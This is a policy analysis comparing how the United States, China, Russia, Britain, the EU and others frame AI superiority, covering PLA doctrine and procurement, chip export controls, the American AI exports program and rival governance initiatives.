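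Under the defence chapters of the *15th Five-Year Plan*, the PLA is to "fast-track" unmanned, intelligent forces and ways of countering them. It is also to make more use of data and develop an "intelligent military system". Tang writes in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that these points are new to five-year plans under Xi.

The plan also calls for a better channel to bring civilian technology into the armed forces. Tang takes this as a sign that years of military-civil fusion have not removed the obstacles. The PLA's newspaper warned in 2019 that the policy was moving slowly or even stalling in some regions.

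None of these texts explains how AI would help win a battle. Fuller accounts come from less authoritative works. The best known is *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University with a 2020 edition. Military scholars write it to teach officers, and unlike an order or a five-year plan, it is not binding. It is good evidence of how Chinese officers learn to think about war, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership has decided.

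Probasco and colleagues, drawing on Pentagon assessments, describe a specific role for AI in PLA doctrine. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that its forces rely on to work together. In "multi-domain precision warfare", the PLA uses AI to help find the weak points in that system, then strikes them. Chinese theorists also write about "cognitive domain operations", which aim to change what an enemy's leaders and public believe, if possible without open fighting.

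### What China asks of every country

In December 2021 Chinese diplomats submitted a paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks all countries, and especially the major ones, to:

- "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage";
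- never use military AI "as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony";
- keep weapons under human control and make sure that people can suspend them at any time;
- restrict the military use of AI data;
- avoid using technologies too early if they could cause serious harm.

The ministry asked countries to do these things "while developing advanced weapon systems and enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities". It did not ask anyone to stop building weapons, and it did not say what would make a capability illegitimate.

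In November 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The two earlier papers on the subject, from 1995 and 2005, had no chapter on emerging technologies, according to Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. The new one has a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI. It states that human beings, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war, and that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race".

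The same sentence also says that China "advances its military intelligence". The phrase is almost certainly a translation of *zhinenghua*, not a reference to spying. The government thus promised in a single sentence to stay out of an AI arms race and to keep adding AI to its armed forces.

### Can both be true?

The Chinese government calls its defence policy "defensive in nature". On this view, a country that will not attack first is not in an arms race, however many weapons it builds. The State Council Information Office wrote in 2025 that a stronger Chinese military "always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces". It said China builds weapons in response to military trends around the world, national security, the practical needs of defence and the PLA's own state of development.

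The first of those reasons weakens the explanation, because "global military revolution trends" are largely changes in other countries' militaries, and in an arms race each country arms in response to the others.

The word "absolute" helps the government more. In its 2019 white paper, it accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority", and in 2025 it wrote that "a certain country" sought "absolute strategic superiority". The request in the 2021 paper therefore seems aimed mainly at the United States. China describes itself as far behind, so it gives up nothing by promising not to seek an absolute advantage. It can still try to catch up or take a modest lead.

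The promises also have a gap over Taiwan, where a war is most likely. The Foreign Ministry opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine the sovereignty and territory "of other countries", but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. In the 2019 white paper, it made "no promise to renounce the use of force" there. By Beijing's definitions, the PLA could use AI in an invasion of Taiwan without breaking any of these commitments except those on how it fights.

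Foreign analysts have mostly read the diplomatic papers as an effort to look good. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from India's Takshashila Institution, says Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible power. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the position paper "gibberish" because it does not settle whether China will build weapons that kill on their own. That is too harsh, since human control and the ability to suspend a weapon are real conditions, although the ministry proposed no way of checking them.

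The military and diplomatic texts are compatible, mainly because the diplomatic ones rule out little. Neither set indicates how large a lead China wants.

### What the PLA asks companies for

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to select the requests from a larger collection, and used a language model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals. Their study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, but leaves most requests for robots and self-driving vehicles to later work.

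| Function | What the official texts say | What the PLA requested |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Make more use of data and networks | Software that combines satellite, drone, radar and sonar data to find ships, submarines and ground targets |
| Command decisions | Develop an "intelligent military system" | Forecasts of world events, planning aids and tools that match intelligence to a target's location |
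| Unmanned systems | Speed up unmanned, intelligent forces | A system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles |
| Information operations | Condemn disinformation; name no Chinese use | Deepfake systems and tools for studying and influencing online audiences |
| Cyber operations | Strengthen defence and deter attacks | Intrusion detection, tracing of attackers and tests of encryption |
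| Space | Oppose weapons in space; protect Chinese satellites | Tracking of satellites and interference with their signals |

The PLA's requests focus on the areas where it feels weakest. Many concern detecting submarines, where the United States has a large advantage that could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. The PLA asked for AI that recognises vessels by their sound and helps torpedoes home in on them. It also wanted maps for this work showing ocean noise, salt levels and temperature, all of which affect sonar.

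The PLA wants decision-support software for a similar reason. Like many armed forces, it wants to help commanders choose, but it also hopes the software will make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its own officers. Some of the tools would serve national strategy, collecting news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters.

This is much more detail than any white paper contains, and more than armed forces usually publish. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was so explicit because it wanted bids from commercial firms that had never worked for it. Most of the projects are small, with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

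A request also shows only what a unit wanted, not that anyone supplied a working product or that soldiers use it. CSET did not count requests by purpose, because many were too vague or covered several uses, so the study does not show whether the PLA cares more about submarines or deepfakes. The documents are no longer online, and CSET does not cite them individually because they are sensitive, so other scholars cannot easily check its reading.

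Drones are the largest omission, since Chinese leaders name them more often than any other use of AI. An article in *Foreign Affairs* by the same three researchers found that the PLA was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, according to The Decoder's summary, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. At its parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft built to fly beside piloted jets. Governments choose what to display at parades, but this display is consistent with both the five-year plan and the purchasing documents.

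### Who wins the contracts

For an earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They counted 1,560 winners and studied the 338 that had won at least twice.

| Kind of supplier | Known value of contracts, $ million | Average contract, $ | Leading winner |
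|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 242.9 | 747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), 90 contracts |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 100.8 | 170,048 | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts |
| Universities and research institutes | 43.4 | 161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts |

CETC makes radars, command systems and software for drone swarms. The "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that have long worked for the armed forces, won 114 contracts between them. One of them, Harbin Engineering University, won a contract to model how a swarm of underwater drones could reorganise itself during a mission.

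Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and made up almost three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners. Two-thirds of these companies were less than about fifteen years old. This is some evidence that military-civil fusion is working better than Tang's account suggests, although McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused the change. Many of these firms probably have hidden or informal ties to the state. The newcomers also get the smaller contracts, and state-owned companies received almost two-thirds of the money.

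The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny fraction of Chinese military spending. The notices exclude secret contracts, which may well be the largest. The number of notices rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The "AI-related" label is broad and includes virtual reality and data storage as well as language models.

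More recent notices show the PLA buying general-purpose models. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from three years of documents that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercial language models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that dozens of procurement documents in six months were for tools based on DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. The extent of military use is harder to establish, because Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had found. Reuters did see a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one for Alibaba's Qwen.

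### Where purchases and promises conflict

Of the PLA's requests, those for deepfake tools conflict most clearly with China's diplomatic papers. The State Council Information Office wrote in 2025 that no nation should abuse information technology "to disseminate disinformation". One PLA request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, sound, pictures and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library" and let users replace faces and heads in videos. The PLA also asked for software to detect deepfakes, but the need for fakes to train that software would not explain a request for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, or another that grouped such equipment with loudspeakers and public-address drones.

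The evidence on space is less conclusive. China opposes "the weaponization of outer space", while the PLA has sought algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and which way it is facing. These would help someone aim a weapon, but they also help to avoid collisions. Probasco and colleagues point out that the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object under observation. The PLA has also requested tools to interfere with satellite signals, which is plainly a hostile purpose, though the equipment could be on the ground rather than in space.

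The Foreign Ministry's request for restrictions on data is too vague to break easily, but it fits poorly with PLA requests for "deep web crawling and big data mining" and for systems that combine data from every kind of sensor.

China's most important promise is to keep humans in control, and the procurement studies cannot show whether it would keep that promise. Most of the decision aids they describe would advise a person. But no operator could closely watch every aircraft in a system that steers more than 80, so the software would have to make many choices itself. The studies do not state whether it would also choose when to fire.

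The PLA's purchases mainly target American submarines, ships and satellites. This supports the government's claim that its aims are defensive, since a weaker power would do the same to keep a stronger one away from its coast. But so would a country preparing to attack Taiwan, so the pattern cannot show that the aim is defensive.

### Intelligence and internal security

China's first white paper devoted to national security, published in May 2025, calls national security the "cornerstone" of the country's modernisation (Chinese government, 2025). Its "holistic" idea of security extends to newer threats, including those from AI (The Diplomat, 2025). The "fundamental task" is political security, which means preserving the Communist Party's leadership and the socialist system.

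The *15th Five-Year Plan* also puts political security "at the top of the agenda" and promises to crack down on infiltration, subversion and separatism. Its four chapters on domestic security do not mention AI, but they do refer to "technology empowerment" and to computer support for "grid management", in which officials divide a neighbourhood into small areas and watch over each one. The State Council's 2017 plan and AI Plus discuss AI in policing more openly.

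The PLA's requests give some of the detail, although policing the public is not its main job. Many were for systems to guard bases, with cameras that recognise people in masks or from the side, and one specified storage for at least five million faces. Another was for an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people across WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and other services. It would look for gambling, gaming and the use of VPNs, which let people get around China's internet controls. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether these people were soldiers or civilians.

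Some military suppliers also work for the police. iFlytek separated from iFlytek Digital in 2021, but its executives remained among iFlytek Digital's owners. iFlytek helped to develop China's first mass voice recognition and monitoring system and, according to McFaul and colleagues, has also played a key part in surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet.

Recorded Future (2025) found that the PLA had designed, and probably bought, intelligence systems based on generative AI. It judged that the PLA and Chinese arms makers had very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese language models. The aim was to make intelligence work faster, cheaper, more accurate and larger in scale. The requests that CSET collected fit this description and include rapid translation from Ukrainian and English, recognition of important leaders' voices, and automatic weekly and monthly reports.

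All of this concerns military intelligence. The CSET studies cover only PLA documents, so they leave out purchases by the police and by the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian spy agency. The official texts do not describe how the ministry uses AI to recruit agents, intercept messages or break into networks. American intelligence chiefs do publicly discuss their analysts' use of AI.

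## What would each state do to rivals and share with other countries?

American officials plan to withhold AI technology from rivals and supply it to friends. Chinese officials condemn withholding and promise to share, though China also has less to withhold, because American companies design the most advanced AI chips and Taiwanese factories make them.

### The AI Action Plan's third pillar

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan devotes the last of its three pillars, a set of 16 actions, to other countries. It proposes to turn the American lead into "an enduring global alliance" and to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

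| Subject | Actions | What officials would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | 1 | Collect offers of complete AI packages from groups of companies, and help sell them |
| International bodies | 1 | Argue for light regulation and against authoritarian influence |
| AI chips | 2 | Check where chips are, and use intelligence agencies to find diverted ones |
| Chip-making equipment | 1 | Extend controls from whole machines to their parts |
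| Allies | 4 | Get other governments to adopt matching controls |
| Frontier models | 4 | Test American and foreign models for security risks |
| Biosecurity | 3 | Screen orders of synthetic DNA and test models for biological risks |

Seven of these actions would keep technology from adversaries, and only one would sell it to anyone.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so the proposals on chips are mostly about enforcement. One is to explore features that verify a chip's location, for example by timing how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. The proposal on chipmaking equipment addresses a gap in the controls, which covered the main machines but left out many of their components.

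The plan is toughest on allies. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the essential machines in chip factories, so an American ban achieves little if those companies keep selling to China. The White House wants allies to follow US controls and "not backfill", meaning not to sell China what American firms are barred from selling. If allies do backfill, the plan calls for tariffs or use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the US claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. The White House also wants allies to stop adversaries from supplying allied defence industries or buying controlling stakes in them.

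The United States also builds alliances through cooperation. The State Department runs Pax Silica, a group of partner countries that work together on AI supply chains. In June 2026 the department announced new initiatives to expand the group, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026). *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the State Department added a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies.

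Chip controls do little to stop distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, because it requires user accounts, not smuggled hardware. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered partnerships to counter distillation. According to analysts at Fudan University, these include joint "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department took the much blunter step of putting two of Anthropic's models under export controls.

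### Selling the whole stack

Trump turned the plan's one export action into an order on the day the plan came out. In Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), he said the United States must ensure that its AI "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". One stated purpose is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

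Groups of companies, which the order calls consortia, had to offer packages with five layers:

1. chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security measures;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

Each consortium also had to name its target countries, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help it wanted. That help can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, feasibility studies and political risk insurance.

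The Commerce Department began taking proposals on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order, according to its *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher, explains that the packages could not include Chinese companies or technology. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

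On 16 November the department chose the first 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from what officials call a "menu", and that the sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. A customer who bought Salesforce's full-stack package would run its AI agents on Salesforce's platform, using models from Salesforce and other companies, on Salesforce's cloud system in American data infrastructure. To leave, the customer would have to replace several layers of the stack at once.

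From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for a single deal that included only the layers the buyer needed. Officials may have concluded that many governments want chips or software rather than all five layers.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration must use the programme as economic statecraft and not simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The 33 designations show which companies want to sell, but not whether the programme is meeting that goal. The useful test will be whether countries that were likely to buy Chinese technology choose American packages because of the federal help.

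### From partners to customers

In NSM-25, Biden wanted to develop AI rules with a wide range of partners and spread the technology's benefits. Under Trump's order, partners adopt rules that Americans have already written. The State Department is to help them create "pro-innovation" regulation that suits American AI systems, and to analyse foreign rules that make American products less competitive. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes a senior trade official as saying that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies".

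But Biden's actions were less generous than his memorandum. In January 2025, his Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy none, and most other countries could buy up to about 50,000 each through 2027 unless their governments or companies made special arrangements. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

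Qatar was among the capped countries. On 23 November 2026 it agreed a deal for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company may receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. In return, Qatar accepts security requirements for physical and remote access, as well as checks on who the customers are, and American officials will monitor compliance.

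The two limits are not fully comparable, because Biden's cap excluded chips that approved American cloud companies installed. Even so, the national company's share alone is about double that cap. A rich government that accepts American conditions can get more chips under Trump's policy than under Biden's, but it gets them as a customer, and American companies will run most of them.

### Chips for China, with conditions

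The AI Action Plan says that "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing is a matter of national security. Six months later, the administration began allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models.

US officials had agreed in January 2026 to consider each application to export the chips to China separately, subject to security conditions. The US government approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The chips, made in Taiwan, had to enter the United States and be subject to a 25% tariff before going to China. This route lets the government profit from the sales without an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids.

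China then limited the purchases itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import licences, and that most of each company's American-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the remaining obstacle was Beijing's approval.

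Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume.

Both governments have acted as if chip sales make the buyer dependent on the seller. Krishnan hoped the sales would weaken Huawei, and Beijing restricted them to protect its own chipmakers, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

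### Renting is harder than buying

A Chinese company can also rent American chips in another country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out new restrictions on this, which took effect on 19 November 2026. An overseas data centre now needs an American licence if it supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other places under an arms embargo. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

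박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H200 chips would reach the threshold, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think smugglers are more likely to divert chips to China from these countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file reports. This favours American companies over local ones, so an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

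The bureau warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Those countries could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing across South-East Asia. Days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's government said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of powerful chips.

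Washington already decided case by case which Chinese companies could buy chips, and now it also decides which can rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim was to treat remote use more like physical shipment. Washington can therefore allow H200 sales to Alibaba while restricting what Alibaba rents in Johor, which gives it control over Chinese access without the complete denial that the AI Action Plan implied.

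The rule also gives Trump something to bargain with. The bureau released it four days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, and it took effect the day it was released. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders were friendly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

### The Chinese offer

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It declares that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development, and it opposes attempts to disrupt supply chains through technological monopolies or unilateral coercion. It says suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they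 sell to. Beijing also wanted developing countries to have more say, and supported talks at the United Nations on an international body for AI.

Most of these principles require no sacrifice from China. China followed them in July 2024 with a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build their AI abilities, which passed without a vote and with American support. That September it promised to run ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. This is a small programme for a country that hopes to lead the world in AI, but other governments could check whether China kept its promise.

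The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. Its 13 points cover subjects including digital infrastructure, open-source technology, shared data, energy use, technical standards, safety, and training for developing countries (the "Global South"). Unlike the White House plan, it does not assign work to named agencies, and it contains no budget.

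Li Qiang, China's prime minister, used the same conference to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. It was still a proposal in November 2025, when Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea. Chinese officials said it would encourage joint innovation, help close the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules. They did not explain in the original announcement how members would vote, who would pay or whether decisions would be binding. Without those details, it is unclear whether members would share control of the organisation or China would dominate it.

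Open models are the most useful part of China's offer so far. A hospital in Kenya or a start-up in Brazil can download a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, run it on local computers and change it. Neither Beijing nor the developer can then take that copy away. But Chinese companies release these models mainly for their own commercial reasons, so Beijing is partly taking credit for private decisions. The companies could also stop releasing them.

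China's offer largely leaves out chips. China does not have enough advanced chips for its own companies, so it could not easily match the 300,000 that Washington has agreed to let Qatar buy.

### What each wants in return

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Adoption of American standards and security requirements | Common standards through international bodies, where Chinese companies are active |
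| Dependence | Reliance on American chips, clouds and models, with Washington licensing the chips | Less reliance on American models; possible reliance on Chinese updates, clouds and equipment |
| Votes | Support for light regulation and for matching export controls | Support for a larger UN role and for the proposed organisation |
| Data | Information about who uses the chips; American law can reach data that US cloud companies hold abroad | Wider sharing of data; Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services |

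American demands are much more explicit than China's. A country that wants American chips can read the conditions in a licence or agreement and can expect inspectors. China's public texts contain hardly any conditions, which makes its offer attractive but harder to assess. If a government accepts Chinese training or joins a Chinese-led body, Beijing may later expect its support on other matters, and the governance documents would not show this.

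Neither China nor the United States openly asks for votes. China doesn't need to, because developing countries are a majority in the UN General Assembly, and a plan to give them more influence there also weakens American influence. The AI Action Plan favors agreements among a few governments over "sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies", where the United States has fewer reliable supporters.

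How a country uses foreign AI largely determines whether its data goes abroad. People who use a Chinese company's app or cloud send data to China, but they can avoid this by downloading a Chinese model and running it on a local machine. The same is true of American clouds and open models.

### Accusations and replies

The White House accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for face recognition and surveillance. It has also ordered studies of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and whether they contain "backdoors". China answers in general terms that countries should respect each other's political systems. That principle may reassure governments worried about foreign interference, but it doesn't reassure the people they monitor.

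Chinese officials accuse Washington of seeking a monopoly. Li warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and Chinese diplomats regularly say that the United States stretches the idea of national security to cover ordinary trade. The Fudan analysts had a more specific criticism of NSPM-11. Trump ordered officials to share intelligence findings about threatening foreign AI with allies, and the analysts expect differences in technology to become differences in "security postures". They also think countries inside the American circle will have to accept its standards while those outside lose access, and that AI will therefore spread in blocs.

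The export programme supports the first half of that prediction, since the AI Action Plan requires deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The second half is less certain, because the five countries under the new chip rule can still apply for licences and the plan offers American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

American officials reply that buying the best technology makes a country stronger. Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

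China has also used supply chains in the way its initiative condemns. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and said it would review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. The next month, after Xi and Trump reached a truce, it suspended the rules for a year. Beijing presented the controls as a response to American pressure, which may be true, but they would have affected buyers in many countries.

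In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### Countries outside both camps

The AI Action Plan has no separate offer for countries that want to join neither side. The United States will sell to them, perhaps with a loan, if they join its alliance or at least meet its security conditions, and may punish them if chips leak to China. China promises them equal rights, training, open models and a voice in making rules, but little of the hardware that large AI systems need.

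Such a country does not have to choose one supplier for everything. The new chip rule depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, so a Thai company could run a downloaded Chinese model on licensed American chips. The American programme keeps Chinese technology out of its own packages, so single-layer deals suit a government that wants to combine American and Chinese technology better than the full stack does.

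The poorest countries have fewer options. They can make little use of a free model without computers and reliable electricity, or of access to American packages they cannot afford. The promises most relevant to them are small. Trump's order offers feasibility studies and loans, and the Chinese plans offer courses and help with digital infrastructure.

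## Do other states seek superiority, or something else?

Russia, Britain, the European Union, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all want a prominent place in AI, but none has made it official policy to outdo every rival. Although they differ greatly in wealth, alliances and access to American chips, they all start from a weak position because the United States and China together had about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025.

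| Government and texts | Aim in its own words | First economic use | Military or intelligence use | Dependence it fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: strategy of 2019, amended in 2024; Putin's speech of November 2026 | "Leading positions" in AI | Planning, forecasting and management in business | National security in general terms; Putin has since linked AI to defence | Foreign systems that someone abroad could switch off |
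| Britain: AI Opportunities Action Plan and Strategic Defence Review, both 2025 | To be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" | Public services | A "digital targeting web" that links sensors, commanders and weapons | AI that others build and Britain cannot influence |
| European Union: AI Continent plan and Apply AI strategy, both 2025 | "Becoming a global leader" in AI | Health care | Situational awareness and command systems | Foreign chips, clouds and models |
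| India: strategy of 2018 and IndiaAI Mission of 2024 | "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India" | Health care | Left to a separate defence programme | Foreign models and computing power |
| UAE: strategy to 2031 | To be "one of the leading nations in AI by 2031" | Energy and natural resources | Cybersecurity | Oil income, more than foreign technology |

### Russia since "the ruler of the world"

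In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", but he also said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead. People often quote the first remark as if it were Russian policy.

The strategy Putin signed two years later was more modest. CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), summarises the strategy's purpose as making Russia "a leading AI power", which allows for other leading powers.

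By 2024 Russia's main concern was sanctions. In his amendments to the national AI strategy, Putin blamed new difficulties partly on "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", according to the state news agency TASS. He also added a definition of "strong artificial intelligence", according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. Officials expected the strategy to be worth up to 11.2 trillion rubles to the economy, or about $136 billion at the exchange rate of late November 2026, according to *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), a notice from Russia's Institute of the Information Society.

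Putin called for another update to Russia's national AI strategy on 26 November 2026, at a conference held by Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops much of Russia's AI. According to reports of the speech, the strategy runs to 2036. Kommersant's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026) traces it to the strategy he signed in 2019, which covered the period to 2030.

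Two Russian outlets drew opposite conclusions from the speech. RBC, a business news site, reported that Putin had revised his remark about ruling the world by saying that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority. Infox reported that he had repeated the remark and reminded the audience that he had made it ten years earlier. He probably did both, since a leader can believe that AI will decide who has power and also that having the best model isn't enough.

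The second belief suits a country that cannot afford the best model. Putin complained that the cost of the most advanced models keeps rising and warned that their commercial success "is most likely not guaranteed", according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). He said Russia should instead get people and autonomous systems to work well together and spread AI throughout the economy.

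His fear of dependence was much more specific. Russia must never find that someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. 栾 (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, lists his four demands for Russian models:

- digitise large amounts of reliable data to train them;
- give users of every mobile operating system in Russia a page where they can choose an AI model, including Russian ones;
- create conditions that speed up adoption, so that investing in the models pays;
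- use AI more in research, to turn results into products faster.

He also wants private investors to help build data centres, and nuclear plants large and small to power them.

Putin's idea of sovereignty extends to what people think. He said a model trained on foreign values passes those values to millions of users without their noticing, and Kommersant quotes his concern for the sovereignty of "our thinking". He wanted Russia to prove the advantage of its values as well as preserve them, so this part of his policy is not purely defensive.

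It is less clear how much of the policy is about war. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the key topic of a Kremlin meeting in April 2026 was the link between AI and national defence. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) describes the same meeting as mainly about faster adoption and technological independence. Both accounts describe self-reliance as a goal, which in the www1.ru account means training models without any foreign software libraries. Russian companies are some way from that, and have partly replaced Western technology with Chinese technology. T-Bank, for example, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen.

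### What "leader" and "maker" mean elsewhere

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* for the UK government, which published it in January 2025. He wanted Britain to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI". He also wanted it to have "true national champions at critical layers of the AI stack", so that it would gain economically and have a say in AI's values, safety and governance. The plan is meant to make Britain hard to do without, even if it lacks the best chips or the largest data centres, because it would own something that the companies with them had to buy.

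In its reply, the UK government agreed to expand "sovereign" computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. A year later, it reported five new zones for data centres and a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies. In September 2025, American technology companies had promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, about sixty times the unit's maximum. The government evidently counts AI as homegrown if British companies build it, even when much of the hardware and money comes from abroad.

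The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses grander language. Its AI Continent plan of April 2025 has the objective of "becoming a global leader" in AI. Two months earlier, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had said that the AI race was far from over and "global leadership is still up for grabs". The plan would support up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. But the Commission also noted that only 13.5% of European companies were using AI. Its Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, aimed to increase AI use in ten industries and the public sector, and encouraged public bodies to prefer European products.

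Europeans had recent reason to worry about depending on the United States. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump never enforced, treated ten EU countries as close partners and put the other seventeen under limits, even though they all share a single market. Three American companies also hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group. Europe has leverage of its own, because the world's most advanced chips can't be made without machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Neither strategy proposes using that leverage to hold rivals back.

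The Commission has since tried to lighten its own rules, proposing in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It gave a mostly practical reason, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but the proposal also brought it closer to American arguments about regulation.

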